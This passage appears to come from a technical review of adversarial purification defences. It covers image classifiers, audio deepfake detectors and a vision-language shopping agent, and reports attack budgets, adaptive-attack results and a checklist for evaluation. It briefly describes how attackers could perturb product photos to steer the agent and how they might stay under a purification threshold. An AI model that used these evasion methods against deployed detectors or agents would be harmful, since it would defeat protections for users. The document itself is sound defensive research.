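With averaging, CARSO's purifier removed nearly all of its classifier's robustness. Adversarial training protects a classifier against small changes to natural pictures, but a purifier's output can differ from the original by more than that. Yuezhang and Wei found that purified CIFAR-10 pictures were about twice as far from the clean originals as an 8/255 attack can move them. An attacker who steers the purifier can therefore expose the classifier to a much larger change than any it trained on.

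The two methods' errors can also add up when there is no attack. An adversarially trained classifier has usually lost some clean accuracy, and the purifier then removes detail that the classifier needs. CARSO lost another 5.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 on TinyImageNet, where the decoder had to rebuild more complex pictures. Fine-tuning can recover some of this loss, as it did in AToP, but only for the classifier and kind of pictures used in the fine-tuning.

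A purifier's randomness can also keep a weak attack from revealing these problems. A second purifier doesn't necessarily add independent protection, either. Wang and colleagues found that perturbations computed through one simple diffusion purifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, also worked against the other purifiers in their study. These perturbations transferred better than those from several attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. Hiding which purifier is in use may therefore protect a system less than its owner expects.

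### Purifying only suspicious audio

Audio deepfake detectors decide whether a recording contains real or synthetic speech. An attacker can add a faint perturbation to synthetic speech so that a detector accepts it as real. Purification is especially risky for these detectors because it may erase the faint traces of synthesis they rely on.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify only recordings that look attacked. Write s(v) for the detector's score for real speech on a recording v, and v̂ for a lightly purified copy. The method computes

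d(v) = s(v) − s(v̂)

and purifies v strongly if d exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the detector classifies the original recording. The threshold is the mean of d on unattacked recordings plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Light purification changes the score of attacked recordings much more than that of unattacked ones, so the method flagged over 90% of attacked recordings and left most others alone.

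The purifier is an image diffusion model that Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned on spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is over time. They measure the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts synthetic speech. The table shows the sum of the rate on unattacked recordings and the average rate under three attacks, and lower is better.

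| Detector | Purify everything | Purify flagged recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 12.56% | 5.61% |
| RawGAT-ST | 11.26% | 5.18% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 29.69% | 21.65% |

Selective purification kept the error on unattacked recordings within one point of the undefended detector's and allowed a stronger purifier setting. Applying that setting to every recording instead gave a higher error under attack in all nine combinations of detector and attack, partly because it distorted the real speech in the test.

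These attacks were computed on the detector alone. In the adaptive test, purifying flagged recordings still had the lowest combined error on RawGAT-ST (14.17%, compared with 18.33% for purifying everything). On AASIST its error was 25.00%, higher than the 20.00% for simple quantisation of the audio signal. The test used BPDA with 20 steps and eight runs per step, on 120 synthetic and 120 real recordings. The attack's objective was to raise the final score, with no separate term for keeping d below the threshold. An attacker who added such a term might avoid strong purification.

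Two of the nine rival defences add noise to the recording at test time, and both considerably increased errors on unattacked recordings. None of the nine retrains the detector, so the results do not show how selective purification compares with noise training or adversarial training.

### Full-resolution inputs to vision-language agents

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, used AgenticPure, an evaluation procedure for agents, to test purifiers on the inputs to a vision-language agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent answers questions about text in photographs and picks one of five products on a rendered shop page.

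Many diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure-VLM, first shrink the input to 256 × 256 pixels. For one purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, this lowered clean accuracy on the text questions by 35.7 points. Running it on overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points with a vote over 20 runs, or 10.8 points when the agent used the average score of four runs. On the shop pages, the loss was 16.5 points with shrinking and 3.0 without. A purifier that works on CIFAR-10 can therefore fail on a web page because shrinking makes the text unreadable.

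The attacks on shop pages changed one product photo by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. Lin, Guo and colleagues designed some of these attacks to survive JPEG compression and resizing. The full-resolution purifier kept 85.0% accuracy against those. JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels and adding noise kept at most 40.0% at settings where clean accuracy was about the same as the purifier's.

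| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, full resolution | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The first column gives accuracy against the worst perturbation in a larger collection. The adaptive test covered 60 pages and ran for 60 steps, averaging over only two purifications at each step. Lin, Guo and colleagues describe the purifiers' adaptive scores as upper bounds. It seems credible that purification ranks above the simple transformations, but the 80.8% figure could fall considerably under an attack that averages over more purifications.

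Adjusting purification to each input helped for audio but not here. SSNI was 18.3 points less robust than a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy. The results may differ because the methods measure different things. SSNI measures how unusual the picture looks to a diffusion model, and smooth perturbations look ordinary. Kayhan and Yan measure how much a light purification changes the detector's output, which is closer to what the attacker is trying to manipulate.

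The simple alternatives in this study all alter the input at test time and leave the agent's model unchanged. The study therefore does not test whether noise training would protect the agent equally well without the extra processing.

### A practical order of work

1. Tune noise training first, with clean pictures in every batch. Record clean accuracy, accuracy on the expected corruptions and accuracy under attack for the classifier alone. If attacks are the main concern, include an adversarially trained classifier.
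2. Add an existing purifier without further training. Run it at the resolution the classifier needs, and adjust the noise level on clean and perturbed inputs together.
3. Compare four systems: the plain classifier, the trained classifier, and each of them with the purifier. Compute a separate attack for each system, with gradients through all of its parts.
4. If the purifier helps, fine-tune either the purifier or the classifier on the other's output. Change one at a time, and include a control with the same amount of training on clean pictures, as Liu and colleagues did.
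5. Repeat the attack with more steps and more averaging, and once with the random numbers known. If the system combines several predictions, replace the combination rule with a plain average and see whether robust accuracy collapses.
6. Compare the gain under attack with the loss on clean inputs. By the same break-even calculation as for corrupted pictures, CARSO's published CIFAR-10 figures (a loss of 5.3 points and a gain of 8.4) would justify its purifier only if more than 39% of inputs were attacked, assuming that all errors are equally costly. A system where one successful attack is very costly can justify the purifier at a much lower share, but if the adaptive test shows no gain, the purifier should go.
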